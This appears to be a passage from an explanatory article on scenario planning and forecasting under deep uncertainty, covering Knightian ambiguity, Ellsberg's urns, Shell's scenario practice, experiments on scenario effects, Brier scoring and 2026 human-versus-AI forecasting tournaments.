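# Scenario planning under deep uncertainty: how planners and forecasters separate risk from ambiguity

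## Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

Scenario planning is a strategic planning method in which an organisation describes several possible futures, called scenarios, and tests its plans against each. Energy companies, water authorities and transport departments use it for decisions that bind them for decades. Each scenario has to be internally consistent but need not be a forecast. The method is most useful under deep uncertainty, where the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, the model of the system, the probabilities of its inputs or the value of its outcomes. A city deciding on a sea wall, for example, may have rival climate models, no agreed probabilities for them, and residents who disagree about what the shoreline is worth.

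Decision theory starts from an easier case. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely an event is, and the probabilities of a complete list of mutually exclusive events add up to 1. Utility is a number for how much the chooser values an outcome. To find the expected utility of a plan, the chooser multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

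EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

A bet that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and nothing otherwise, has an expected utility of ½u(100) + ½u(0). The bet is worth $50 to someone who values money in proportion to its amount. Someone who values the second $50 less than the first will pay less than $50 for the bet, which economists call risk aversion.

A coin toss is an example of risk, which is uncertainty about an outcome whose probabilities the chooser knows or can estimate with confidence. Ambiguity is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. People have disagreed for about a century about whether this distinction should affect a sensible person's choices.

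### Knight and Keynes

The American economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, sorted probability judgements by the evidence behind them. A gambler can work out the chance of a six from the symmetry of the die, which Knight called a priori probability. An insurer cannot deduce the chance of a fire this way, but can count how often similar buildings burn, which gives a statistical probability. For many decisions, neither method works, and people rely on what Knight called estimates. His example is a manufacturer considering a large commitment to expand his works. The manufacturer can quantify some of the factors, but there are too few similar cases to tabulate the chance that his final estimate is wrong. Knight proposed using "risk" when the probability can be measured and "uncertainty" when it cannot. Economists now call the unmeasurable kind Knightian uncertainty,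 or ambiguity.

Knight did not think the line between risk and uncertainty was sharp. He conceded that nothing is absolutely unique and that one could always ask what proportion of factory extensions succeed, but he found it hard to imagine anyone acting on the answer. He was interested in insurance. A company that faces many independent hazards with measurable odds can pool them and turn its losses into a predictable cost, but nobody can pool a one-off judgement about a new factory. In Knight's theory, profit comes from bearing the uncertainty that no one can pool.

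Knight's distinction concerned whether objective odds exist. He held that the manufacturer does form a probability of his own and, where a single event is at stake, treats it like any other probability. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, follow a 1987 paper by Stephen LeRoy and Larry Singell in rejecting the view, held by many later writers, that Knight's manufacturer has no probabilities in mind. But Knight also wrote that action depends as much on a person's confidence in an opinion as on how favourable the opinion is, which is closer to the modern idea of ambiguity than his official definition.

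John Maynard Keynes went further in the same year. He treated a probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, the degree of belief that the evidence warrants. In *The Measurement of Probabilities*, a chapter of *A Treatise on Probability*, he set out to "limit, not extend" the popular doctrine that every probability is measurable. As Machina and Siniscalchi reconstruct the theory, some probabilities have numerical values, mostly where the evidence supports a judgement that several cases are equally likely. Others have no number but can still be ranked, and some pairs cannot be ranked. For example, a person setting out for a walk may be unable to say whether rain is more likely than not, less likely than not, or as likely as not. Keynes's probabilities therefore form a partial order, and Machina and Siniscalchi regard this as the earliest formal account of beliefs that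 no set of probability numbers can represent.

### Savage's single probability

The reply to Keynes and Knight was that a person who cannot state the odds still has to choose, and that the odds can be inferred from those choices. Frank Ramsey, a young Cambridge philosopher, showed how in 1926. Suppose someone is indifferent between a sure outcome with utility b and a bet that yields utility a if some event happens and c if it does not. Ramsey defined the person's degree of belief in the event as (b − c)/(a − c). If a is 100, c is 0 and the person is indifferent between the bet and a sure 30, the degree of belief is 0.3, even if the person has never thought of that number.

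Ramsey assumed that people maximise expected utility. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived this from conditions on choice. Two of his axioms matter most. Under the sure-thing principle, if two plans give the same result in some event, the size of that common result should not affect the choice between them. If a large and a small factory would lose the same amount in a recession, for instance, the owner can compare them using only the years without one. A second axiom requires that a person's choice of which event to bet on should not depend on the prize. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies these and a few further conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility with a single probability for each event, though these probabilities may differ widely from person to person.

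On this view, Knight's manufacturer and the gambler with a die differ only in where their probabilities came from. Savage offered the axioms as norms that a reasonable person would want to obey on reflection, so occasional mistakes do not refute them. A critic has to find a case in which reasonable people break the axioms, realize it, and still do not change their minds.

### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One holds exactly 50 red and 50 black balls. The other holds 100 red and black balls in a proportion unknown to the chooser. A bet pays $100 if the chooser draws the named colour and nothing otherwise. Within either urn, most people are indifferent between betting on red and betting on black. But when they can choose the urn, most prefer the known one for a bet on red, and most also prefer it for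 a bet on black.

Let p be the chooser's probability of drawing red from the unknown urn, so the probability of black is 1 − p. Let the utility of $100 be 1 and the utility of nothing be 0.

1. A bet on red is worth ½ with the known urn and p with the unknown urn. Preferring the known urn means that p is less than ½.
2. A bet on black is worth ½ with the known urn and 1 − p with the unknown urn. Preferring the known urn means that 1 − p is less than ½, so p is greater than ½.

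The probability p cannot be both below and above ½. Risk aversion does not resolve the contradiction, because every bet has the same two prizes and only the chance of winning differs. The minority who prefer the unknown urn for both colours face the same contradiction with the inequalities reversed. Someone who sets p at exactly ½ avoids it but has no reason to prefer either urn.

Suspicion of a trick would not explain the respondents' choices, because anyone who thought the unknown urn had been filled with black balls would avoid it when betting on red but prefer it when betting on black. A more serious objection is that someone who must use the unknown urn can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to back. The chance of winning is then ½p + ½(1 − p), which is ½ whatever the urn contains, so the unknown urn seems no worse than the known one. Ellsberg acknowledged that such randomising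 could alter the choices, and he excluded it by fixing the colour in each question. Planners usually cannot choose their side of the bet either. A company that owns a power station, for example, cannot toss a coin to decide whether it gains from high or low demand.

Ellsberg's other example directly concerns the sure-thing principle. A single urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A person compares bet I with bet II, and then bet III with bet IV.

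| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

The most common answer is to choose I over II and IV over III. Bets I and II pay the same on yellow, and so do III and IV. The two pairs differ only in that shared payment, which is nothing in the first pair and $100 in the second. By the sure-thing principle, this difference should not affect the choice, yet it reverses it. Choosing I over II implies that red is more likely than black. Choosing IV over III implies that "black or yellow" is more likely than "red or yellow", and therefore that black is more likely than red. The common answer is still appealing because bets I and IV have known chances of winning, one in three and two in three respectively.

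Ellsberg gathered his evidence informally, by putting hypothetical questions to colleagues, many of them leading theorists, and letting them reconsider after seeing the conflict. Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu kept to the axioms. Jacob Marschak broke them cheerfully. Howard Raiffa broke them, felt guilty and went back to his analysis. Raiffa concluded, Ellsberg reports, that people might need more drill. Savage, when Ellsberg last tested him, wanted to keep choices that violated his own principle. These responses don't establish how common the pattern is, which was left to later laboratory and survey work. But Savage had rested his case on what reasonable people accept after reflection, so the example seriously weakens it. The example also contradicted Knight, who had discussed almost the same urn and thought that a person ignorant of the mixture would have to bet as if the chances were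 equal.

Ellsberg used "ambiguity" to mean a quality of the chooser's information that depends on its "amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity'". Ambiguity can arise from a small sample or from a large body of conflicting evidence. He expected to find it in the results of research and development, the performance of a new president and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. It falls well short of total ignorance. In the three-colour urn, the chooser knows that red has a probability of one third, so the only possible distributions are those in which black has some probability λ between 0 and ⅔ and yellow has the remaining ⅔ − λ. These distributions form a belief set, which is the set of distributions a person is not confident enough to rule out. A few draws from the urn would narrow it. When Ellsberg let people imagine an evenly split sample of two or four balls from the unknown urn in his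 first example, they became somewhat less reluctant to use that urn, but the pattern of choices stayed much the same.

### When climate models disagree

*Modeling Uncertainty as Ambiguity* (Ilut and Schneider, 2022) gives an example closer to real planning problems than artificial urns. Someone wants to value insurance against the sea rising by more than one foot by 2050, but different climate models imply very different probabilities for that event. An expected utility maximiser assigns a probability to each model and averages their forecasts. Suppose three equally credible models give probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The average is one third, so a policy that pays $90,000 if the event occurs has an expected payout of $30,000.

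Now suppose that research resolves the disagreement, and every model gives a probability of one third. The average is still one third and the expected payout is still $30,000. An expected utility maximiser values the policy exactly as before, whatever their utility function, because they treat doubt about the right model as another lottery with known odds and average across the models. Ilut and Schneider doubt that a sensible person would respond this way, since the new evidence ought to make people more confident and their behaviour ought to reflect that.

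Savage's side has a partial answer, which appears in Keynes's puzzle about an urn with an unknown mix of balls. The chance of drawing red is one half whether every mixture from 0 to 100 red balls is equally likely or each ball separately has an even chance of being red. But if a ball is drawn, put back, and a second drawn, the chance that both are red is 33.5 percent on the first assumption and 25.25 percent on the second. So someone who assigns a single probability to every event still responds to doubt about a model when several bets depend on it. An insurer with policies in a hundred harbours should care whether the climate models agree, because one wrong model could ruin it through losses in all of them at once. This answer doesn't help the owner of one house with one policy, and in that case the two views still differ.

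Someone who is averse to ambiguity, preferring known odds to unknown ones in otherwise similar bets, does respond to disagreement between models in a single case. While the models disagree, a person whom flooding would hurt values insurance as if a large rise in sea level were relatively likely, and a person who would gain from higher seas acts as if there will be little change. When the models converge, the set of probability distributions that each person considers plausible shrinks to one, and both become less cautious. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalised this behaviour in their multiple priors model, published in 1989.

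### Possibilities that nobody has listed

In all of these examples the chooser has a complete list of what can happen. The ball is red, black or yellow, and the sea rises by more than a foot or it does not. Planners often lack even that. An electricity company in 1990 might have argued about the odds of high and low demand for years without listing an outcome in which its own customers sold power back to it from their roofs. It is worth keeping three situations apart:

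- known odds, as with the fair coin or a large pool of fire policies (risk);
- unknown odds over possibilities that the planner has listed, as with the unknown urn or the rival climate models (ambiguity);
- possibilities that nobody has listed, for which there is no event to attach a probability to.

Deep uncertainty can include ambiguity and possibilities that planners have not listed. It also covers disagreement about how to value the outcomes, which evidence about probabilities would not settle.

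In 1949, the English economist George Shackle tried to build a theory for unlisted possibilities. Probabilities must add up to 1, so anyone who thinks of a new possibility has to take some probability away from the old ones. Shackle proposed measuring how surprised a person would be by each outcome instead. In an example that Machina and Siniscalchi retell, four equally qualified candidates apply for a post. Each has a probability of one quarter, but nobody would be surprised to see any one of them appointed. If four more equally qualified candidates apply, the probabilities of the first four fall, but the appointment of any of the eight would still surprise nobody. Ellsberg thought Shackle carried the idea much too far, because Shackle also applied it to the throw of a die. Shackle denied that one could say anything useful about which side would bat first in a cricket match if Australia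 batted first on a one and England on any other number. Most people would bet on England and give good odds. Shackle's account still captures something about how a list of possibilities grows that a fixed set of probabilities does not.

### The plant example

An electricity company has to decide how to prepare for demand twenty years from now. It can build a large plant (plan A), add small units in stages (plan B), or build nothing (plan C). Its planners have written three scenarios, for high, medium and low demand, and worked out what each plan would earn over its life, in millions:

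| Plan | High demand | Medium demand | Low demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: large plant | 120 | 50 | −40 |
| B: small units in stages | 70 | 45 | 10 |
| C: no building | 15 | 20 | 20 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the company values money in proportion to its amount, so that expected utility and expected payoff are the same. The payoffs are settled, but the company's forecasters disagree about the probabilities, and no record of similar decisions is good enough to decide between them. The company is therefore in roughly the position of Knight's manufacturer.

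The oldest response to such a gap is to treat the scenarios as equally likely because there is no reason to favour any of them. Philosophers call this the principle of insufficient reason. Keynes objected that the probabilities then depend on how the possibilities are listed. In one of his examples, as summarised by Machina and Siniscalchi, a person who knows nothing about population would have to hold that a man is as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and also as likely to live in England as in France. Both can be true only if the man has no chance of living in Scotland or Wales. The company's planners face the same problem. If they had split the low-demand scenario in two, one after a recession and one after a rise in efficiency, equal weights would have given low demand a probability of one half instead of one third.

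With the list as it stands, each scenario has a probability of one third, and the expected payoffs are:

- plan A: (120 + 50 − 40)/3 = 43.3 million;
- plan B: (70 + 45 + 10)/3 = 41.7 million;
- plan C: (15 + 20 + 20)/3 = 18.3 million.

An expected utility maximiser with these probabilities builds the large plant, by a margin of less than 2 million over the small units.

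## How planners build scenarios without probabilities

The electricity company's expected payoffs depended on which scenarios its planners listed and on the weights. Scenario planners put most of their effort into the list. They look for a few futures that differ enough to expose the weak points of a plan. Many decline to say how likely each future is, although other forecasters dispute that choice.

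### From RAND to Shell

In the 1950s Herman Kahn, an American strategist at the RAND Corporation, began writing accounts of possible futures for the US military. He later founded the Hudson Institute, which ran similar exercises for large companies. Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel developed a related practice in France. According to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), the Americans came to attach probabilities to outcomes, while the French concentrated on what ought to happen. Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell did neither and required only that a scenario be plausible.

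In 1965, Shell introduced a computerised planning system that projected its business six years ahead, on the assumption that the world would stay much the same. According to *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on the company's scenario archives, the first alternative came in 1967, when planners Pierre Wack and Ted Newland joined an exercise with Kahn on the world up to 2000.

In *Scenarios* (1985), Wack recalls trying the method at Shell's French subsidiary. It was uncertain whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would loosen the rules that limited Shell's share of the French oil market. Combining these uncertainties gave four scenarios, which led only to "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions". In 1971, the planners prepared another set for Shell's top management. Each scenario was internally consistent and the numbers were reasonable, but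 managers found nothing in them to act on.

Wack decided that the planners had focused on uncertainties and neglected what was already settled. He compared such predetermined elements to heavy rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows the rain has fallen can predict that the flood will reach the foothills within two days and Benares some days later. His team checked each oil exporter's reserves against its ability to spend oil revenue usefully. Saudi Arabia had vast reserves but could not spend the income, while Indonesia could have spent it but lacked the reserves. No exporter had both ample reserves and ample capacity to spend, so none had a reason to keep raising output as fast as Shell's forecasts required.

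In September 1972 Shell's planning team showed top management a set of scenarios in which oil supply was disrupted in 1975, when the exporters were due to renegotiate prices. A second set showed what would have to happen for business to continue as usual. One scenario in the second set required three "miracles", including large discoveries in every oil province at once. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of sufficient discoveries at 30 percent in each province, but thought success in all of them very unlikely. By 1973 the team was certain there would be a disruption and unsure only about its timing, its size and the reactions to it. The oil embargo began that October.

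### From two uncertainties to a tested plan

The two-by-two matrix that many people associate with Shell is closer to Wack's disappointing French trial, and Wilkinson and Kupers point out that it was never central to Shell's practice. Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s, later promoted the matrix at the consultancy Global Business Network. Versions differ, but the electricity company could work through it as follows.

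The planners start with the decision they face, which is to choose among plans A, B and C over a twenty-year horizon. They then list the forces that could affect the result, such as population, fuel prices, building standards, electric cars, factory closures, rooftop solar panels and the regulator's policy.

Next they separate what is predetermined from what is uncertain. Everyone who will be over twenty at the horizon is already alive, so the number of adults is fairly predictable, apart from migration. The company also knows the age of its existing power stations. Mistakes at this step are serious because a force that the planners wrongly treat as settled will take the same value in every scenario.

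From the uncertain forces the planners pick the two that matter most to the decision. The two should be able to vary separately, or some of the combinations will make no sense. Suppose they choose how fast customers switch to electric cars and heating, and how much power customers generate for themselves. These give four cells, each with a level of demand for the company's own power:

| | Customers generate little power | Customers generate much power |
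|---|---|---|
| Fast switch to electric cars and heating | High demand | Medium demand |
| Slow switch | Medium demand | Low demand |

If the two medium cells lead to the same payoffs, the planners can merge them, which leaves the three scenarios of the plant example. The planners don't assign probabilities to the cells, and equal weights would again depend on how they had divided up the possibilities.

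The planners then write a story for each scenario, explaining how the world gets there from the present. In the low-demand story, batteries might become cheap, builders might fit solar panels to every new house, and a steelworks might close. Without such a story, "low demand" only puts a number on an obvious uncertainty, as Wack complained most companies' scenarios did. Wilkinson and Kupers report that sets of three scenarios tempted Shell's managers to take the middle one as a best guess, and that two became the norm from 1989. In the plant example, a manager who makes the same mistake and treats medium demand as the forecast will build the large plant, which earns 5 million more than the small units if the forecast is right and loses 40 million if demand turns out low.

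Finally, the planners test each plan in every scenario. The large plant is best under high or medium demand, and building nothing is best under low demand, so a company that planned for a single forecast would never choose the small units. Yet they are the only plan that earns at least 10 million in every scenario and still gains substantially from high demand. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* recommends this kind of flexibility for a plant that would pay off in a boom and fail in a recession, either by building in stages or by signing contracts to sell off spare capacity. The test shows the trade-off, but the company still needs a rule for choosing. Four cells also cover few of the possible combinations of forces, so some analysts use computers to search for scenarios.

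### Scenarios too close to the present

Planners can follow all these steps and still describe a future much like today. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning* attributes this to people's tendency to start from the present and adjust too little, their trouble imagining what they have not experienced, and their overconfidence in narrow ranges.

The managers who receive the scenarios can also make them more like the present. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a case from NASA's Johnson Space Center by Steven González and Loizos Heracleous. In 2005 a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that took account of commercial and foreign spaceflight. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic.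 At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which kept the centre in its traditional role. The rejected idea of working as an "integrator" with companies and other countries later gained support, and the centre formed partnerships with industry.

The leaders had in effect applied a test of plausibility, which proved unreliable. An electricity company in 1990 might likewise have rejected as implausible a scenario in which customers sold power from their roofs. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, therefore propose going beyond plausibility as well as probability. Wack's solution was to include a surprise-free scenario in which managers would recognise their own outlook, and then to show them how much had to go right for it to come true.

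### The Oxford approach

*A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, describes how planners at Oxford's Saïd Business School start with the user's "ghost scenario", the often unspoken picture of the future on which the user's current strategy depends. They draw out its assumptions, ask the user which ones matter most, and build futures in which those assumptions fail. They keep a scenario if it is plausible and useful to that user. They do not estimate its likelihood, because they consider this impossible under deep uncertainty.

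Fazer, a Finnish food company, had been asking what would happen if its sales or margins fell sharply. Its strategy team found these questions too inward-looking. Interviews with senior managers produced 15 shared assumptions, many of them about raw materials. Twenty senior staff worked on eight of these in a two-day workshop. Within about a month the team had half a dozen possible futures, some of which it dropped as too similar or irrelevant. In one that it developed further, climate change badly damaged the crops Fazer depends on and countermeasures fell short. Until then the team had treated climate change mainly as a reason to cut emissions.

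The British insurer Unum gave workshop groups cards with opposing claims, for example that AI would create skilled jobs or that it would displace workers. The groups had to link a set of claims into a believable chain of events up to 2040. The final scenarios differed on two uncertainties, the effect of AI on the demand for workers and the extent of government intervention. The Oxford approach can therefore produce something close to a matrix, although planners choose the uncertainties differently. The planners also used language models to help write the stories, which they estimated cut the time needed by 50 percent at Fazer and 40 percent at Unum.

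For the electricity company, the user might be the director who has to approve the large plant. The three demand scenarios vary how much power customers buy, but all assume that the regulator will let the company recover its building costs through its prices. An Oxford-style exercise would look for an assumption like this and write a future without it, in which the payoffs themselves would change. But the approach depends heavily on the user, who may prefer not to question the assumption that most needs questioning. The favourable accounts of Fazer and Unum also come from people who took part, since a manager from each company co-wrote the article.

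### Scenarios that never reach a decision

Chermack and colleagues give scenario planning three purposes: better strategic decisions, learning within the organisation, and managing under uncertainty without trying to predict the future. They acknowledge that scenarios vary widely in quality and that no standard criteria exist for judging it. Some contributors to the journal issue they introduce think that stories alone lack the numerical detail a company needs to set a bid or time an investment.

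Many scenarios have no visible effect on decisions. Belinda Wade and her co-authors, whose study Chermack and colleagues summarise, examined the public reports of 24 large Australian companies that had used climate scenarios. Most gave little detail about their assumptions or how the scenarios had informed strategy, and only some showed concrete changes in investment, business model or risk management. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* describes an American water utility whose planners wrote varied scenarios of supply and demand, but most operational managers did not know what to do with them. When someone proposed another exercise ten years later, few wanted to take part.

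Planners can check for this problem before they start. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful exercise with a failed one and concludes that preliminary interviews can help show whether an organisation is receptive. Warning signs include managers who defend a failing strategy, put off a difficult choice or pass responsibility to others. Fazer dealt with the problem by requiring each of its businesses to say what it would need to address in each scenario.

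### Experiments on judgement

Researchers have run only a few experiments on whether scenarios change people's judgement, and those on confidence have had conflicting results. In Schoemaker (1993), *Multiple scenario development*, MBA students forecast quantities such as profit margins or market share for strategic issues they chose, and put a range around each forecast. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less overconfident. But the study had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges just because they reconsidered their forecasts. Schoemaker also found that asking people for reasons why an extreme outcome might occur could narrow their ranges, because they did not believe the reasons.

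In 1996, Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek did use a control group and found the opposite. They asked psychology undergraduates to forecast topics such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over five decades. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than those who had read none. The undergraduates probably knew less about these subjects than the MBA students knew about theirs, which may explain some of the difference.

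In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) report an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced framing bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. Framing bias is the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes are described in another way, for instance as losses instead of gains. But the students rated the quality of their own decisions, so the improvement in quality may reflect satisfaction with the process.

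The most realistic evidence comes from *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014). The researchers ran one-day workshops at three American transport agencies, where invited experts judged real investments over a thirty-year horizon. The experts gave their opinions some days before the workshop, after working with one scenario, and after discussing all the scenarios.

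At a seaport, the experts considered 15 investments. Between the first and last rounds, 198 of 285 judgements changed, but average confidence barely moved, from 0.811 to 0.814. There was also no overall change in confidence at a state transport department's workshop on 16 investments. At a federal agency, 27 experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure. The least flexible strategy, committing to specific projects, fell from 65 to 50 percent of choices, while one of the more flexible strategies rose from 12 to 23 percent.

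In the plant example, this would mean shifting from the large plant towards the small units. But these workshops had no control group either, and a day of discussion with other experts might have had the same effect without scenarios. The questionnaire also told the experts which strategies were more flexible. The statistical test treated the 351 pairs of choices as independent although they came from only 27 people, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest.

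More worryingly, working with a single scenario tended to make experts view an investment more favourably if it was useful in that scenario. The researchers randomly assigned experts to scenarios within each type of organisation. At the seaport, when experts changed their view of an investment, the new view was more favourable in 47 percent of cases overall, but in 63 percent of cases where their group had judged the investment useful in its scenario. Some of this may be learning, since the experts had found new uses for the investment, but being assigned a scenario is not evidence that its events will happen.

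Adding steps to a story makes it less likely but can make it more convincing. If a story has five steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only about a 33 percent chance. *Mind Wide Open* describes an exercise in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts to imagine various futures for Canada and for the Japanese economy. Some of them came to believe in so many of the stories that their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 1. Schoemaker thought planners could use this weakness, since a vivid story may be needed to shake someone's confidence in a single forecast. Planners who do this need to present several contrasting stories, or they may replace one overconfident forecast with another.

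Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, used a laboratory business simulation in which players had to abandon a previously successful strategy to do well. Scenario analysis helped them switch by strengthening their belief in a new strategy, although the effect depended on their earlier performance.

### What the Shell record can show

Shell's reputation has done more for scenario planning than any experiment. In an anniversary book, Shell (2013) described its decision makers as "mentally prepared for the worst" when the 1973 crisis came. The magazine strategy+business credits the scenarios with alerting directors to that crisis, the 1979 price shock, the 1986 collapse of the oil market and the fall of the Soviet Union. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, which Schoemaker co-wrote, instead describes the first scenarios as farsighted but ignored, and lists Shell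 among the many organisations that failed to anticipate the fall of the Berlin Wall. Wack's account lies in between. He estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the 1972 scenarios, and wrote that the embargo convinced any managers who still had doubts.

The record shows that Shell's planners described a price rise led by the exporters before it happened, gave sound reasons for it, and were wrong about the date by about two years. This supports Wack's search for predetermined elements. It is weaker evidence for the value of considering several possible futures, because by 1973 the planners were treating the disruption as a firm forecast. A 1967 study at BP, a rival company, had also foreseen that the exporters might restrict supply.

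Nobody knows how Shell would have fared without its scenarios. By 2013 its planners had produced 34 rounds of global scenarios and updates, and some were bound to resemble later events. Others did not, such as the 1977 scenario in which President Carter's moral leadership restored confidence. If scenarios are not predictions, as their defenders say, then the ones that resembled later events cannot count as successful predictions. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls success stories like Shell's extremely weak evidence and recommends studying failures.

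Shell used scenarios for more than improving its own plans. Wack's team presented them to the governments of the main oil-consuming countries, and *Ghost in a Shell* argues that the company used them to promote a picture of the future in which oil companies still had a leading role. The team's survival for half a century is therefore poor evidence that its work led to better investment decisions.

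## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

The scenario planners at Shell and Oxford declined to say how likely their scenarios were. Other forecasters object that a manager told only that demand may be high, medium or low will still act on some view of the odds. In the plant example, the large plant earns 50 million more than the small units under high demand, 5 million more under medium demand and 50 million less under low demand. It therefore has the higher expected payoff whenever the probability of low demand is less than the probability of high demand plus a tenth of the probability of medium demand. A director who approves the large plant to maximise expected payoff is assuming that this condition holds, even if no one has stated any probabilities.

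Vague words can hide an assumption about probability. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that a force of Cuban exiles had about a 30 percent chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues retell the story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* as an example of the vague language that is still common among foreign policy analysts, who often defend it on the grounds that world politics is too complex for numbers.

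### Scoring and calibration

Anyone can check a numerical forecast against the outcome. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting an outcome that occurred as 1 and one that did not as 0. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance that a president will lose office this year, and so a 40 percent chance that he will keep it. The score is:

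- if he loses office: [(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)²]/2 = 0.16;
- if he keeps it: [(0 − 0.6)² + (1 − 0.4)²]/2 = 0.36.

The Brier score squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25 whatever happens. Because the difference is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 60 percent and says so can expect an average score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36, which is 0.24. Exaggerating to 90 percent raises the expected score to 0.33.

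A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because an event with a 60 percent chance often fails to happen. Over many forecasts, one can check calibration, which is whether events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and so on for other probabilities. A forecaster can be calibrated without helping anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. A second forecaster, who says 80 percent on two days in seven and 10 percent on the rest, and is right about those frequencies, is also calibrated but scores a better 0.11, because these forecasts separate the days when rain is likely from the days when it is not.

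### How much precision helps

Between 2011 and 2015 Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The project called the top 2 percent of its forecasters each year superforecasters. Friedman and colleagues analysed 888,328 of the project's forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. They divided the scale from 0 to 100 percent into bins, moved each forecast to the middle of its bin and measured how much the Brier scores got worse. Two bins correspond roughly to writing only "we judge that", three to stating low, medium or high confidence, and seven to choosing from a list of phrases such as "unlikely" and "almost certain".

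| Average worsening of the Brier score | Seven official US phrases (2015) | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Rounding made every group's forecasts less accurate, so even the untrained forecasters' numbers held information that coarser language would have lost. But most of the loss in accuracy came from using only two or three categories. For forecasters as a whole, seven well-chosen phrases were almost as accurate as exact percentages.

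The superforecasters' figures look more dramatic than they are. If someone gives an event a 1 percent chance and it does not happen, the score is 0.0001. Moving the forecast to the middle of the lowest of seven equal bins, about 7 percent, makes the score roughly fifty times worse, although both forecasts were good. With two bins, the superforecasters' median loss was 142 percent, far below their average of 562 percent. Friedman and colleagues found that, within their data, the benefit of precision did not depend on extreme probabilities or short horizons. But all the horizons were short by a planner's standards. The average forecast was made 76 days before its question closed, and the electricity company is planning about a hundred times further ahead.

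### Forecasting tournaments in 2026

Tournaments now also compare people with AI systems. The forecasting platform Metaculus sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question on a scale where 0 means equal performance. In spring 2026, they trailed by 1.25 points over 99 shared questions, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap then shrank to 0.26 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

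On a separate benchmark, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result, partly because an AI system that relies on market prices will copy the market's overreactions to news. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. *The copier line* points to a limit on both sides, reporting that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark did worse than the market price they could see, and none demonstrably beat it.

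*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, in August 2026. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and he now works with a company that makes an AI forecaster. Cheap, competent forecasts would let a planning team ask hundreds of short-range questions instead of ten. But the spring questions at Metaculus all resolved within about five months, and a typical one was how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Near parity on such questions does not show that people or machines can forecast electricity demand twenty years ahead.

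### Kay and King's objection

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King argue in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020) that asking for a probability is a mistake in many important decisions. They distinguish uncertainty that people can resolve by looking up a fact or using a known probability distribution from radical uncertainty, where people cannot list all the possible outcomes, as with the future of the internet or of a marriage. Past frequencies do not supply the missing probabilities, because the processes that produced them keep changing.

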